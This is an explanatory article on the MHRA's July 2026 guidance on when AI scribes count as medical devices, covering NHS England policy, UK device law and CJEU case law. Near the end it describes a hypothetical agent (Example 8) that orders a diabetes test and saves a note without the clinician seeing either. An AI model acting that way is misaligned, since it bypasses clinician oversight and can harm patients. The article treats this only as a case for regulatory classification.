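# The MHRA's July 2026 guidance on when an AI scribe is a medical device

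## What AI scribes are and how the guidance came about

An AI scribe is software that records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and turns it into a document such as a transcript, summary or letter. UK officials usually call it ambient voice technology (AVT). On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces medical device law in the UK, published guidance on when such software counts as a medical device. A product is a device if it is meant to support diagnosis, treatment or prevention, or to act without a clinician's review, for example by ordering tests. Its maker must then meet the safety and performance requirements for devices. The guidance excludes products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review.

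In practice, this reversed the position on summaries. For over a year, NHS England, which leads the health service in England, had told hospitals and GP practices to use a summarising scribe only if it had medical device status.

### From conversation to patient record

The process starts with a microphone, either in a dedicated device or in something the clinician already carries, such as a smartphone. Products differ in how they capture sound. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for the managers who choose these tools, lists questions for suppliers, such as whether the clinician has to start the recording by hand, whether the microphone can pick up a relative as well as the patient, and whether the software reduces background noise, boosts faint voices or cuts long silences before processing the audio further.

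Speech recognition software then converts the sound into text, and may label who said what. Dictation tools have done a simpler version of this in the NHS for some time. Speech recognition is less reliable with complex terminology, abbreviations, rapid speech, regional accents, and speakers who have a speech disorder or English as a second language. An error at this stage can carry through into everything the software produces afterwards.

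Unlike dictation software, current scribes use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write a new document from the transcript. This is usually a structured clinical note that follows a template. The same model can draft a referral letter or a letter to the patient, link terms to clinical codes (standard labels for conditions and procedures) or fill in fields of the health record. Some products also draw on the patient's existing records. NHS England distinguishes between extractive summaries, which take their content directly from the transcript, and abstractive ones, which combine information into new text. An abstractive summary depends on interpreting remarks correctly. In NHS England's example of an error, a patient speaks hypothetically about an illness and the note records a confirmed diagnosis.

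Some products do more than documentation. GPCE (2025), the British Medical Association's committee for GPs in England, said a scribe might offer prompts for missing clinical information and recommendations such as onward referral. The same product name could therefore already cover both a typing aid and something closer to an adviser.

NHS England's overview for board members, *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, describes the output as a draft for the clinician to review and validate after the visit. Once the clinician has corrected and approved the draft, it goes into the electronic patient record through a direct connection or by copy and paste. NHS England treats the direct connection as essential, because pasting introduces errors and can put a note in the wrong record.

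According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), NHS England advises organisations to delete audio and transcripts once a verified summary exists, unless they have a clear reason to keep them, such as monitoring the tool's performance. Deletion limits how much sensitive data organisations hold, but it also means the clinician's review is usually the last chance to check the note against what people said.

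### The regulator, the health service and the law

The MHRA is an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care and regulates all medicines and medical devices in the UK. NHS England sets conditions for technology in the English health service, and these can require more than the law, but it does not enforce device law. Individual hospitals and practices buy their own software.

The relevant law in Great Britain is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 (UK MDR 2002). The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, a guide to the regulation of mental health software, explains that these regulations give effect to three EU directives, the newest of which dates from 1998. Software falls under the regulations if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Devices are grouped by risk. The maker of a Class I device, the lowest class,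 itself declares that the product complies and registers it with the MHRA. An outside organisation must certify devices in Class IIa and above.

### How summarising came to require device status

The confusion over scribes began with that guide to mental health software. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*, an official list of regulatory updates, dates the guide's first publication to 3 February 2025. In the guide, the MHRA treated a product as a medical device if it had a medical purpose and "high functionality". Processing information with AI counted as high functionality. Storing information, passing it on unchanged, showing fixed content or running a calculation that the user can easily verify counted as "low functionality".

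One of the worked examples was an AI tool that transcribes and summarises consultations. The MHRA rated it as high functionality because the summary goes into the patient's record to help with decisions about care, and because the clinician "may not have time to verify all summaries". Read strictly, the MHRA answered only the second of the two questions in this example. It did not state that a summariser has a medical purpose, although the phrase about decisions on care suggested that it does. The law firm Bristows, in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, calls the text ambiguously written and traces the later uncertainty to it.

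NHS England resolved this ambiguity on 27 April 2025, when it published its first guidance on scribes and treated summarising with generative AI as high functionality that was likely to make a product a medical device. In *AI enabled ambient scribing in healthcare new guidance*, the law firm Burges Salmon described this position at the time as aligned with the MHRA's earlier example, which the firm took to mean that software is a device if it summarises consultations and the summaries go into the patient's record. Bristows, another law firm, goes further and says that NHS England in effect considered every AI scribe to be a device. That overstates the word "likely", but it may be right in practice, since current scribes mainly draft summaries.

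Six weeks later, what had been likely became a requirement. On 9 June 2025 NHS England issued a "Priority Notification" on AI scribes, a letter from Alec Price-Forbes, its national chief clinical information officer. He wrote that many of the suppliers approaching NHS organisations directly had not met basic NHS governance standards. Sky News saw the letter, and Healthcare Management's *Doctors 'using unapproved AI software' to record appointments, investigation reveals* reproduces extracts in which Price-Forbes added that clinicians were still widely using products that did not comply.

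HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* (2025) reported that NHS bodies were instructed to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers of non-compliant products. Price-Forbes named the risks of continuing as clinical safety, data breaches, financial exposure and fragmentation of the NHS's digital strategy. The local trust, GP practice or individual clinician would be liable for a non-compliant scribe.

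Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), advice from a local medical committee, which represents GPs in an area, gives the fullest account of the requirements. A scribe that summarised medical information needed Class I status, and one that produced diagnoses, management plans, referrals or calculations needed at least Class IIa. The many other conditions included data protection and cyber security checks, a named clinical safety officer and evidence of benefit in the NHS. The rule also lost some detail as it was passed on to practices. In its key points, Essex LMC told GPs without qualification that AI scribes require Class I status, and mentioned the link to summarising only later. SSLMCs, another source of advice for GPs, specified that any scribe that summarises consultations needs Class I status at minimum.

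GPs were unhappy about having to do the checking. Tech Monitor reported that David Wrigley, deputy chair of the British Medical Association's GP committee, argued that NHS England should check whether products were safe, secure and suitable for the consulting room.

### The supplier registry

NHS England then created a national list of suppliers, but this did not change who did most of the checking. Its *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), a notice dated 29 October, invited companies to apply. They had to show Class I registration, a current assessment against the NHS's baseline criteria for digital technology, evidence that they monitored their product after its release, and proof of benefit in the NHS. They also had to supply demonstration videos of up to three minutes for each capability.

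The notice described the first requirement as Class I "accreditation", but software makers declare this status themselves. The registry was also self-certified. Companies sent NHS England evidence that they had registered, its procurement staff would make "preliminary completion checks", and local buyers remained responsible for their own due diligence. TORTUS, a scribe that the MHRA examined in its AI Airlock programme for testing regulatory problems, had Class I status. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes it as "currently self-declared as a Class I medical device". The requirement brought legal duties, including monitoring products in use, but it did not mean that an independent body had tested the summaries.

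It is also unclear how consistently NHS England applied its own classes. In June it had placed scribes that produce referrals in Class IIa. In its October notice it asked for Class I, but listed "intelligent identification" of referrals among the possible functions, alongside transcription, summarising and suggested codes. Perhaps this meant picking out a referral that the clinician had already mentioned, but the notice has no definition that would settle the question.

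The registry opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), which announced the launch, urged NHS organisations to use the registry and estimated that the tools could save two or three minutes per consultation. Its main evidence was a study sponsored by NHS England and led by Great Ormond Street Hospital's innovation unit. The researchers assessed one scribe at nine NHS sites in London, including hospitals, GP practices, mental health services and ambulance teams, and evaluated more than 17,000 patient encounters. Clinicians who used the scribe spent 23.5% more of their appointments interacting directly with patients, and appointments became 8.2% shorter. Emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. The announcement contains no figures on how accurate the notes were.

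### The change of July 2026

The first public sign that the Class I rule would be dropped came on 29 June 2026. HSJ (2026) reported, citing several well-placed sources, that the MHRA was about to make clear that most scribe suppliers did not need device status. HSJ called this a major departure from NHS England's policy over the previous year and the loss of a key oversight mechanism, in a market that NHS leaders had likened to the Wild West. It also reported that national leaders wanted to speed up the roll-out.

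The confirmation came a month later, in several documents published on the same day. The MHRA issued a news release and its guidance on scribes. Its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, and NHS England's chief digital, data and technology officer, Rob Thompson, sent a joint letter to the health service. Both organisations also revised the older texts that had produced the Class I rule.

In the new edition of its guide to mental health software, the MHRA replaced one example of a high-functionality product. The old example was an AI transcriber and summariser. The new one is a scribe that suggests diagnoses, where the clinician cannot review the reasoning behind them. The MHRA also removed the old example's remark that clinicians may not have time to verify summaries. It lists the revised example as the only change in the edition.

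NHS England cut more from its own guidance. The text in force in April 2026 still classed summarising as high functionality and likely to make a scribe a device, and still referred to the registry's minimum of Class I. In version 3, dated 29 July 2026, NHS England instead tells buyers to ensure that a product "has been correctly considered under medical device regulation". The appendix, which used to sort scribes by function, now states that they "may or may not meet the definition of a device" and refers the reader to the MHRA. In a new sentence near the start, NHS England says it does not intend to determine which products are devices. Suppliers on the registry need to register with the MHRA only "as applicable". The revision looks hurried in places, because the text still describes version 3 as the second iteration and promises further documents for early 2026.

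In its news release, the MHRA (2026) said that the guidance "does not change the law". That is correct, since the UK MDR 2002 defined a device the same way on 30 July as on 28 July. The MHRA can also argue that it had never called summarisers devices and had said only that they had high functionality. But a supplier who read the official documents in order would have found one answer in June 2025 and a different one in July 2026. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP), which has expressed concern about the decision, also describes it as a departure from the earlier NHS guidance.

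### What force the guidance has

The guidance creates no duties of its own, and a maker's obligations come from the UK MDR 2002. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) states that the agency's guidance documents set out its current thinking and should be treated as recommendations, except where they cite a specific legal requirement. It also states that the text is not a complete or definitive statement of the law. A court could read the regulations differently from the MHRA, but the MHRA enforces them, so a company that follows the agency's published reading runs much less risk than one that relies on its own.

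The guidance covers England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland follows the EU's newer device regulation under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade there, so a scribe that is not a medical device in Great Britain may need a separate assessment for Northern Ireland. The guidance does not cover the safe use of scribes that are not devices, and the MHRA refers readers to NHS England's advice on that subject. That advice applies only to England, so it does not cover hospitals in Scotland and Wales.

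### Why the two bodies say they acted

The first reason they gave was clarity. Tallon said in the MHRA's release that NHS organisations, suppliers and clinicians had been asking which tools counted as medical devices, and that the agency wanted to remove ambiguity. The second reason was speed. Tallon expected the guidance to bring faster uptake of lower-risk tools that cut administrative work, which would give clinicians more time with patients. Thompson made a similar case and said that NHS England would now begin to roll the technology out at scale. Both the release and the letter link the decision to the government's ambition to make the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world, and to the thinking of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which was set up to advise on future rules.

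There was a strong case for clearer guidance, although the MHRA had helped to create the confusion. It is harder to judge whether device status was slowing adoption. Bristows believes that the earlier guidance held up the use of AI in the NHS, and a small company may well have hesitated to take on a device maker's duties for a note-taking product. But 19 suppliers had met the registry's conditions by the day it opened. Essex LMC blamed uneven access to compliant scribes on NHS digital teams' delays in approving connections to GP record systems, and the July guidance does not address those delays.

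In the release and the letter, the two bodies restated that clinicians are responsible for checking what a scribe has written, but did not return to the MHRA's earlier worry that clinicians may lack the time to do so. In the joint letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), Thompson and Tallon announced national support for adoption, starting with outpatient clinics, where they hope that time saved on paperwork will allow more appointments and shorten waiting times. They also told NHS organisations to buy scribes that connect fully to the patient record, whether or not the scribes are medical devices, because later versions are likely to do more advanced work such as ordering medicines and diagnostic tests.

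## Intended purpose, the test that makes software a medical device

Whether a scribe is a medical device in Great Britain depends on what its maker intends it to do, which is judged mainly by what the maker has written about it. The MHRA could therefore announce a position on summarising scribes without new legislation, just by stating what purpose it thinks they have.

### The two definitions

Regulation 2 of *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002* (2002), the UK MDR 2002, contains both relevant definitions. A "medical device" can be an instrument, an appliance, software or almost any other article, provided that its maker intends it for use for human beings and for at least one listed purpose. The listed purposes are "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease"; similar purposes for an injury or handicap; investigating, replacing or modifying the anatomy or a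 physiological process; and the control of conception. To exclude medicines, the definition also requires that a device not achieve its main effect on the body by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means. Software easily meets that condition, so only the list of purposes matters for a scribe.

For any device other than an active implant, such as a pacemaker, the regulations define "intended purpose" as the use the maker indicates "on the labelling, the instructions for use and/or the promotional materials". Together with the definition of a device, this means a product is a device if its maker gives it a listed purpose in any of those places, so a claim in an advertisement counts even if the instructions don't repeat it.

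In its guidance on scribes, the MHRA mentions websites, online advertising and sales presentations as forms of promotion. In its older guidance on apps, the agency also counted an app's category and description in an app store and its developer's social media posts, according to *MHRA seeks to clarify whether an app is a regulated medical device* (2016), an article by the law firm Covington.

A product does not become a medical device just because clinicians use it at work. The MHRA gives the example of software that reproduces medical texts on a screen. A doctor may consult it while diagnosing a patient, but the software's purpose is still to reproduce the text.

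Whether a scribe is a medical device does not depend on whether it uses a large language model or something simpler. The MHRA treats the choice of technology as, at most, one piece of evidence about what the maker designed the product to do. The guidance on scribes has no equivalent of the "high functionality" step in the 2025 guide to mental health software, so the answer depends only on intended purpose.

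### What a claim can do

Two of the guidance's nine examples show that marketing alone can make a scribe a medical device. The scribe in Example 2 summarises a consultation for the clinician to check and correct before saving. Its maker offers it as help with paperwork, and the MHRA says it is not a device. The scribe in Example 7 is "identical in function", but the MHRA says it is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The MHRA treats this claim as sufficient, even though it accepts that the product may have only administrative functions.

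This makes more sense as a rule about what makers promise than as a rule about what software does to patients. If a hospital reads that a scribe guides diagnosis, it may buy the scribe for that reason, and its doctors may start using the summaries to guide diagnosis. The company should then have to show that the claim is true. The MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) tells makers to ask whether the performance they claim is testable, and warns that a purpose is probably inappropriate if they cannot gather clinical evidence for it. The maker in Example 7 would have to demonstrate better diagnosis and better outcomes or stop advertising them, while the maker in Example 2 has promised only to reduce paperwork.

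### What a disclaimer cannot do

In Example 6, the labelling or promotional material describes the scribe as an administrative tool and includes disclaimers that it offers no clinical suggestions or recommendations beyond what was discussed. But the clinician can ask for "generated insights" in the summary, or regenerate the summary to add them, and these can include diagnoses and treatments. The company discusses the feature in its sales material. The software shows the clinician an on-screen warning that insights are not meant to replace traditional methods of diagnosis or treatment.

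The MHRA concludes that this scribe is a device, and any other answer would be hard to defend. The disclaimers describe a product without the insights feature, but the company sells the scribe with that feature included. The on-screen warning arguably weakens the maker's case, because doctors would not need to be warned against replacing their usual methods of diagnosis with the scribe if it only typed up notes.

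A disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" generally has no effect if the manufacturer makes or implies a medical claim elsewhere. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, quoted earlier MHRA guidance that was almost the same, except that the sample disclaimer read "this product is not a medical device". In the scribe guidance, the MHRA also treats warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk and expects manufacturers to address foreseeable misuse first through design, then through other protective measures. A company worried that doctors will treat insights as diagnoses should therefore start by changing the feature.

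The MHRA's reasoning in Example 6 goes slightly beyond the statutory words. It relies on the maker's product, which "clearly highlights features in the user interface" for medical purposes. A user interface is not one of the three places named in the definition of intended purpose, although parts of it might count as labelling or instructions. This makes no difference in the example, because the sales material also mentions the feature, but it would matter for a company that built the same button and never advertised it.

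### "Prediction" and "prognosis"

In five of the nine examples, the MHRA tests the scribe against a longer list of purposes than the one in the UK MDR 2002. The longer list includes "prediction" and "prognosis", which do not appear in the regulations or in the extract from them that the MHRA reproduces earlier in the guidance.

The words come from EU law. Article 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) lists the same seven purposes for disease in the same order and includes the phrase "specific medical purposes", which the MHRA echoes in several examples. That regulation applies in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain. The drafters most likely borrowed the newer European wording out of habit. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, its write-up of a workshop on 5 February 2026, contains a similar slip, listing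 prediction as a medical purpose and citing the 2002 regulations for it.

The extra words make no difference for most scribes. In its examples, every product the MHRA classes as a device has a function connected with diagnosis or treatment, or a maker who claims one. The agency also says that a scribe which works out the probability that a patient has a disease may be providing a diagnosis, so the word "prediction" is not needed to cover it. The extra words could matter for a tool that only forecasts how a known illness will develop. The EU definition covers this as prognosis, but in Great Britain the tool's maker could argue that a bare forecast is not diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment. The MHRA would probably reply that hospitals want such forecasts in order to monitor patients or prevent deterioration. It might well win, but only on the wording of the 2002 regulations, because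 guidance cannot add purposes to a statutory list.

### What the European court decided

Software is not a medical device merely because it is used in a medical setting. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set this out in two cases interpreting the EU directive behind the British definition, so the rule has a firmer basis than guidance.

*Brain Products* (C-219/11), decided in November 2012, was about hardware. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), the Dutch company BioSemi sold a system called ActiveTwo, which records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Read literally, the definition of a medical device covers such a system, because investigating a physiological process is one of the listed purposes. But BioSemi did not design the system for diagnosis or treatment, and its users were researchers in cognitive science. The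 court held that a product can match the wording of the definition and still fall outside the directive if its maker does not intend a medical purpose.

That protects makers of research equipment, but it raises the question of how to treat a maker who doesn't mention an obvious medical use. According to William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices*, the Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, thought that a product whose nature is solely medical must be a device even if the maker does not describe it as one, though he accepted that objective factors alone could not decide every case. His opinion does not bind the court, and a comment in Hospital Pharmacy Europe after the judgment said it remained to be seen how courts would treat such a product.

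*Snitem* (C-329/16) raised the question for software. A French decree had required programs that help doctors prescribe drugs to be certified. Snitem, a trade association, and Philips France challenged the decree, arguing that some of these programs were already medical devices with a CE mark, which entitles a product to circulate freely in the EU. The French court asked whether a program is a device if one of its functions uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses.

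The CJEU answered yes in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017). Citing *Brain Products*, the court said that to be a medical device, software must have a "specifically medical" purpose, defined by its maker, and that use in a medical context is not enough. Software has such a purpose if it compares a particular patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and automatically warns of problems. It does not have to act directly on the body. Software that only archives, collects or transmits data does not have such a purpose, and neither does a program that gives the generic name of a drug the doctor has already chosen or repeats the contraindications in the manufacturer's leaflet.

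A scribe that writes summaries does more than store data but less than check doses, so *Snitem* does not settle whether summarising is itself a medical function. The ruling is more directly useful for Example 6, because the CJEU held that where software consists of several modules, only those that meet the definition are devices, and the maker must identify the boundaries between them. The MHRA describes the whole scribe in Example 6 as a device, but a company that cleanly separated its insights feature from the summariser could argue that only the insights module needs to comply. A button that regenerates the same summary with diagnoses added would make that separation difficult.

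### How much those rulings count in Britain

Both judgments still have legal force in Britain because they date from before the end of 2020, when the UK left the EU's legal order. Under section 6 of the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* (2018), British courts generally interpret surviving EU-derived law in line with CJEU case law from before that date. The Supreme Court may depart from that case law, applying the test it uses for departing from its own decisions. The regulations in *The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 (Relevant Court) (Retained EU Case Law)* (2020) allow the Court of Appeal to do the same, using the same test. Parliament passed a provision in 2023 that would have changed the rules on departure, but Connie Cliff of the law firm Gowling WLG reports that it did not come into force on 1 October 2024 as planned. A High Court judge hearing a dispute over a scribe would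 therefore have to follow *Brain Products* and *Snitem*.

One legal reason for following these rulings no longer applies. For events since 1 January 2024, courts do not have to interpret British regulations, as far as possible, to achieve the aim of the directive behind them. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in *Makeality v Doggo*, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, and the words of the British text now come first. The firm expects the change to matter mainly where British and European wording differ, or where a directive's meaning depends on its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front. The directive and the UK MDR 2002 list the same medical purposes, so there is little difference in wording to argue over. But the judges in *Snitem* relied on a recital for the requirement that software have a specifically medical purpose, which could give a higher court a reason to reconsider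 it. The MHRA still follows the ruling and has written it into its general guidance on software, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

British courts may take into account CJEU rulings made after 2020 but do not have to follow them. This matters because on 2 July 2026, four weeks before the MHRA published its guidance, the CJEU issued a judgment on intended purpose that is hard to reconcile with Example 7.

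The case, *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), concerned blank plastic wristbands on which hospitals print patients' names. The manufacturer, Zebra Technologies, had advertised that the bands help staff check that the right patient gets the right drug at the right dose, and had quoted statistics on medical errors. A German association that combats unfair competition argued that this made the bands medical devices. The court disagreed for two reasons, which Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) sets out. First, the advertising gave general background on safety and presented the bands themselves only as a means of identification. Second, a manufacturer's statements are not enough on their own, because the product must also be objectively capable of performing a medical function, and a blank wristband is not. The judges observed that a name badge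 would identify the patient equally well, as Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device?* (2026) notes.

The claim in Example 7 would pass the first part of this test, since "guides diagnosis" describes a use of the scribe and is not just background. It would probably fail the second. If the scribe has only administrative functions, as the MHRA assumes, marketing claims cannot make it a device under the EU approach. Bird & Bird's *Is Your Healthcare AI Tool a Medical Device?* makes the general point that marketing claims about healthcare do not automatically turn scribes and similar products into devices. So the Example 7 scribe could be a device in England but not in Northern Ireland.

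The MHRA could defend its position using the text of the UK MDR 2002. For active implants, the regulations define intended purpose as the use for which the product is intended and "for which it is suited". The definition for other devices does not mention suitability, which implies that a product can have an intended purpose it cannot fulfil. This is not a strong argument, because the EU definition does not mention suitability either and the CJEU still required an objective function. But the MHRA's approach has the practical advantage of putting companies that falsely claim their products guide diagnosis under the regulator that can demand their evidence.

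### The objection about marketing

The Royal College of Physicians objects to the weight the guidance puts on the maker's stated purpose. It fears that similar technologies will face different regulation because of how companies market them, regardless of what the technologies do in clinical practice.

This can happen, as Examples 2 and 7 show, because the MHRA describes two identical scribes with opposite legal status. But a company whose exaggerated claims bring its scribe under regulation does little harm to patients. It would be more serious if a scribe steered doctors towards diagnoses while its maker described it only as a documentation tool.

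The MHRA says in the guidance that understanding a product's purpose requires looking at its "intended and actual functionality" as part of the clinical workflow around it. Makers should also consider what a reasonable user would expect, given how they have designed and presented the product, and they have to design it to behave consistently with its stated purpose. The agency's 2023 document on intended purpose supports this reading, because it takes the standpoint of an objective observer who considers the technical documentation as well as the labelling and advertising. Such an observer would take account of a diagnosis feature in the design documents even if the brochure mentioned only saving time.

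Lawyers differ in how much they emphasise a product's function. Burges Salmon's Susannah Jury, in *When does an AI Scribe Become a Medical Device?*, calls a product's actual and intended functionality fundamental to assessing its purpose. Bird & Bird tells suppliers that the answer depends on the purpose the maker defines, "and not simply on how the product functions in practice". These views are compatible if function is evidence of what the maker intends but has no independent legal effect. That seems the best reading of the guidance, because the MHRA also says that misuse and unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose. A summariser that occasionally invents a diagnosis is therefore still a summariser in law, unless its maker built it to suggest diagnoses.

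Delegates at the February workshop, which included the scribe maker TORTUS, clinicians, regulators and patient representatives, wanted the MHRA to go further. They thought that if AI tells a user outright that they have a disease, the product's actual function and risks should decide its status, and that neither the maker's stated intent nor a simple disclaimer should be enough. The MHRA published these views with a note that they were not its policy. In its July guidance, it agreed with the delegates about disclaimers and gave function a role as evidence, but it did not make risk part of the test, which the definition in the UK MDR 2002 would hardly have allowed.

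In theory, the guidance therefore deals reasonably well with hidden advice features, but none of its nine examples tests this, because none involves a maker whose documents consistently describe its software as administrative when it is not. The CJEU has now addressed this situation more clearly. Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools?* (2026), a German law firm's commentary, describes the requirement of an objective function as a corrective in both directions, which also stops makers from avoiding regulation by not mentioning a medical purpose. A British court could consider this when interpreting "intended by the manufacturer". The MHRA could cite it too, but would then have to explain why function matters when a company understates its product's medical purpose but not when it overstates it, as in Example 7.

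The MHRA has no comparable answer for two scribes that do the same thing but are marketed differently. If both summarise consultations, both can leave out an allergy, and the risk to the patient does not depend on the marketing. The maker in Example 7 could take its product out of the device regime by deleting a sentence from its website, without changing the software. The MHRA cannot prevent this through guidance, because the regulations define a device by the purpose its maker intends.

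## Where record-keeping ends and clinical advice begins

The UK MDR 2002 lists purposes such as diagnosis and treatment but does not explain how to tell them apart from the related paperwork. The MHRA draws this distinction for scribes through examples. In all five products that it leaves outside device law, the software adds no clinical information of its own and a clinician reviews its output.

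Neither condition appears in the regulations. The MHRA uses them as evidence that a maker's purpose is administrative, so a product that fails to meet one could still not count as a medical device, but its maker would find it harder to argue that the product is only for record-keeping.

### No new information, and a clinician's review

The MHRA words the condition about new information differently across its examples. The maker of a transcription or summarising tool must not intend it to offer suggestions or other information "beyond what was discussed during the encounter". A tool that produces structured data or letters must not derive or recommend new information that would affect the clinician's decisions. A coding tool must work from clinical terms that somebody explicitly mentioned.

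A letter that lists old blood results would not meet the wording for summaries, because it goes beyond what the doctor and patient discussed. It does meet the wording for letters, because the results were already in the patient's record. Taken together, the examples allow a scribe to repeat, shorten, rearrange and look up information, but not to draw a clinical conclusion from it.

The MHRA's wording on clinician review also varies by type of output. It specifies that the clinician checks summaries and structured data before they enter the record, but for transcripts it says only that the clinician receives the text to review and correct as needed.

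Both conditions reflect an idea in the MHRA's *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)* (2022). It says that software that supports decisions may fall outside device law if it only provides reference information, because the clinician ultimately relies on their own knowledge. The July guidance repeats this point but omits the next sentence, which is relevant to some of the harder cases. That sentence says software may be a device if it "interprets or interpolates data" and the clinician does not review the raw data. The 2022 document adds that clinicians increasingly rely on the output of apps and may not look at the source.

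A clinician's review does not by itself keep a product outside device law. In Example 9, a clinician reviews every diagnosis the software suggests, but the product is still a device. The same is true of the scribe with the "generated insights" button in Example 6. A maker can therefore rely on the clinician's review only if the output contains nothing new.

### One consultation, seven outputs

An invented consultation shows where record-keeping becomes clinical advice. Martin Cole, 58, sees his GP, Dr Anand, about his high blood pressure. He takes 5 mg of amlodipine a day, and his reading is 156/94. Dr Anand tells him that this is too high, raises the dose to 10 mg and asks for a blood test to check his kidney function. Cole is waiting for a knee operation, so she also promises to write to the surgical team. In passing, he mentions that he is tired, always thirsty and up twice a night to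 pass urine. These are common symptoms of diabetes, but neither of them mentions it, and the conversation moves on.

The table applies seven of the MHRA's examples to this appointment.

| Type of product | What it produces after Cole's appointment | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript (Example 1) | "I'm thirsty all the time, and I'm up twice a night." | No |
| Summary (Example 2) | "Reports tiredness, thirst and passing urine twice nightly. BP 156/94." | No |
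| Structured data (Example 3) | Medication: amlodipine 10 mg daily. Test to order: kidney function. | No |
| Suggested code (Example 4) | The code for high blood pressure | No |
| Letter (Example 5) | "I have increased Mr Cole's amlodipine. His kidney function was normal in March." | No |
| Report with diagnoses (Example 9) | "Suggested diagnosis: type 2 diabetes." | Yes |
| Autonomous agent (Example 8) | Saves the note and orders a blood test for diabetes before Dr Anand has seen either | Yes |

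The scribe becomes a medical device when it writes "Suggested diagnosis: type 2 diabetes". The transcript already contains every fact behind that sentence, and the scribe adds only the conclusion. This may be the most useful sentence in the table, since Dr Anand missed the connection. Device law applies because the sentence could change what happens to the patient, for better or worse.

The law classifies products, however, and not individual sentences, so the table shows what each maker has designed its product to do.

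### What a scribe may write without becoming a device

The transcript is the simplest case. It might help Dr Anand diagnose diabetes if she reread it that evening and noticed the thirst, but the MHRA does not count this kind of usefulness as a medical purpose. Its example is software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts. The summary may be valuable for decisions about care, but the software has only documented the meeting.

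The MHRA's test is whether the maker intends the software to contribute something to the clinical decision beyond a record of what people said. A legal commentary by Jury, the Burges Salmon lawyer, is less precise. It lists outputs that "clinicians rely upon for clinical decision-making" among the things likely to make a scribe a device. Read literally, that would cover most medical notes, including Cole's summary, because the next doctor who sees him will rely on it.

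The wording of a summary can introduce a probable diagnosis that nobody in the room made. A scribe that writes "polydipsia" has only used the medical term for excessive thirst. But doctors use "osmotic symptoms" for the thirst and frequent urination that high blood sugar causes, so a scribe that writes this phrase has implied a cause. To stay within Example 2, a maker therefore has to get its model to translate ordinary speech into clinical language without interpreting it.

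Example 3 covers more than it first appears to, including medication lists and "order sets", which are groups of tests or treatments that a clinician orders together. The scribe can prepare these forms, which lead to treatment, because Dr Anand has already chosen the drug, the dose and the test. The MHRA took a similar view in 2022, when it said that software for requesting a prescription is unlikely to be a device if its function is only administrative.

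To suggest a code for high blood pressure, the scribe just looks up a term that the doctor used. The closest precedent is *Snitem*, in which the CJEU left a program that gives a drug's generic name outside device law. Symptoms have codes too, so the scribe could suggest the code for thirst.

The letter draws on Cole's record as well as the conversation, which the MHRA accepts as long as the software presents information that already exists. The joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, sent the same day, is less clear. It lists "creating discharge summaries" alongside ordering medicines and tests as examples of more advanced actions that scribes are likely to support. In Example 5, drafting a discharge summary for a clinician to edit is ordinary paperwork. The two texts are compatible if "creating" means finishing the document without a clinician, but a hospital manager who read only the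 joint letter could easily conclude that drafting a discharge summary goes beyond record-keeping.

### The report and the agent

The product in Example 9 at first works much like the letter-writer in Example 5. It takes a conversation or dictation, adds test results from the patient's record and puts them into a template. The MHRA notes that the results may be added "without further processing or transformation of the data". The product is a device because it then analyses the same information and proposes diagnoses, and without that step it would probably not be one.

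The MHRA adds that this product may show little or none of its reasoning, so the clinician has to rely on the software's answer rather than their own knowledge. A scribe that suggests diagnoses would probably still be a device if it explained them, for example by listing Cole's three symptoms under the word "diabetes". The MHRA treats the scribe in Example 6 as a device without saying whether it explains its suggestions, and it said in its announcement that products intended to support diagnosis are regulated, with no exception for those that explain their reasoning. In 2022 the MHRA said that decision support is usually a device when it applies automated reasoning, even a simple calculation.

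There is an exception for calculations that the user can easily verify, but it would not help here. In its guide to mental health software, the MHRA gives the example of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire whose score is the sum of nine answers. The maker has to meet six requirements, one of which is to show through user studies that a typical user can reliably spot a wrong score without a calculator or other aid. Dr Anand can judge whether diabetes is a sensible suggestion for Cole, but she cannot check how a language model arrived at it as she could check a sum of nine numbers.

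The agent in Example 8 breaks both conditions. It decides that Cole needs a test for diabetes, orders it and saves its own account of the appointment, all without Dr Anand. The MHRA bases its conclusion on the product making judgements and taking actions that a clinical professional would otherwise take or oversee. Choosing a blood test because of a patient's symptoms is part of diagnosis, even though the test is not treatment.

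This agent does so much that the example gives little guidance on simpler ones. The MHRA gives examples of products that add new information, both with and without review. For products that add nothing new, it gives examples with review but none without.

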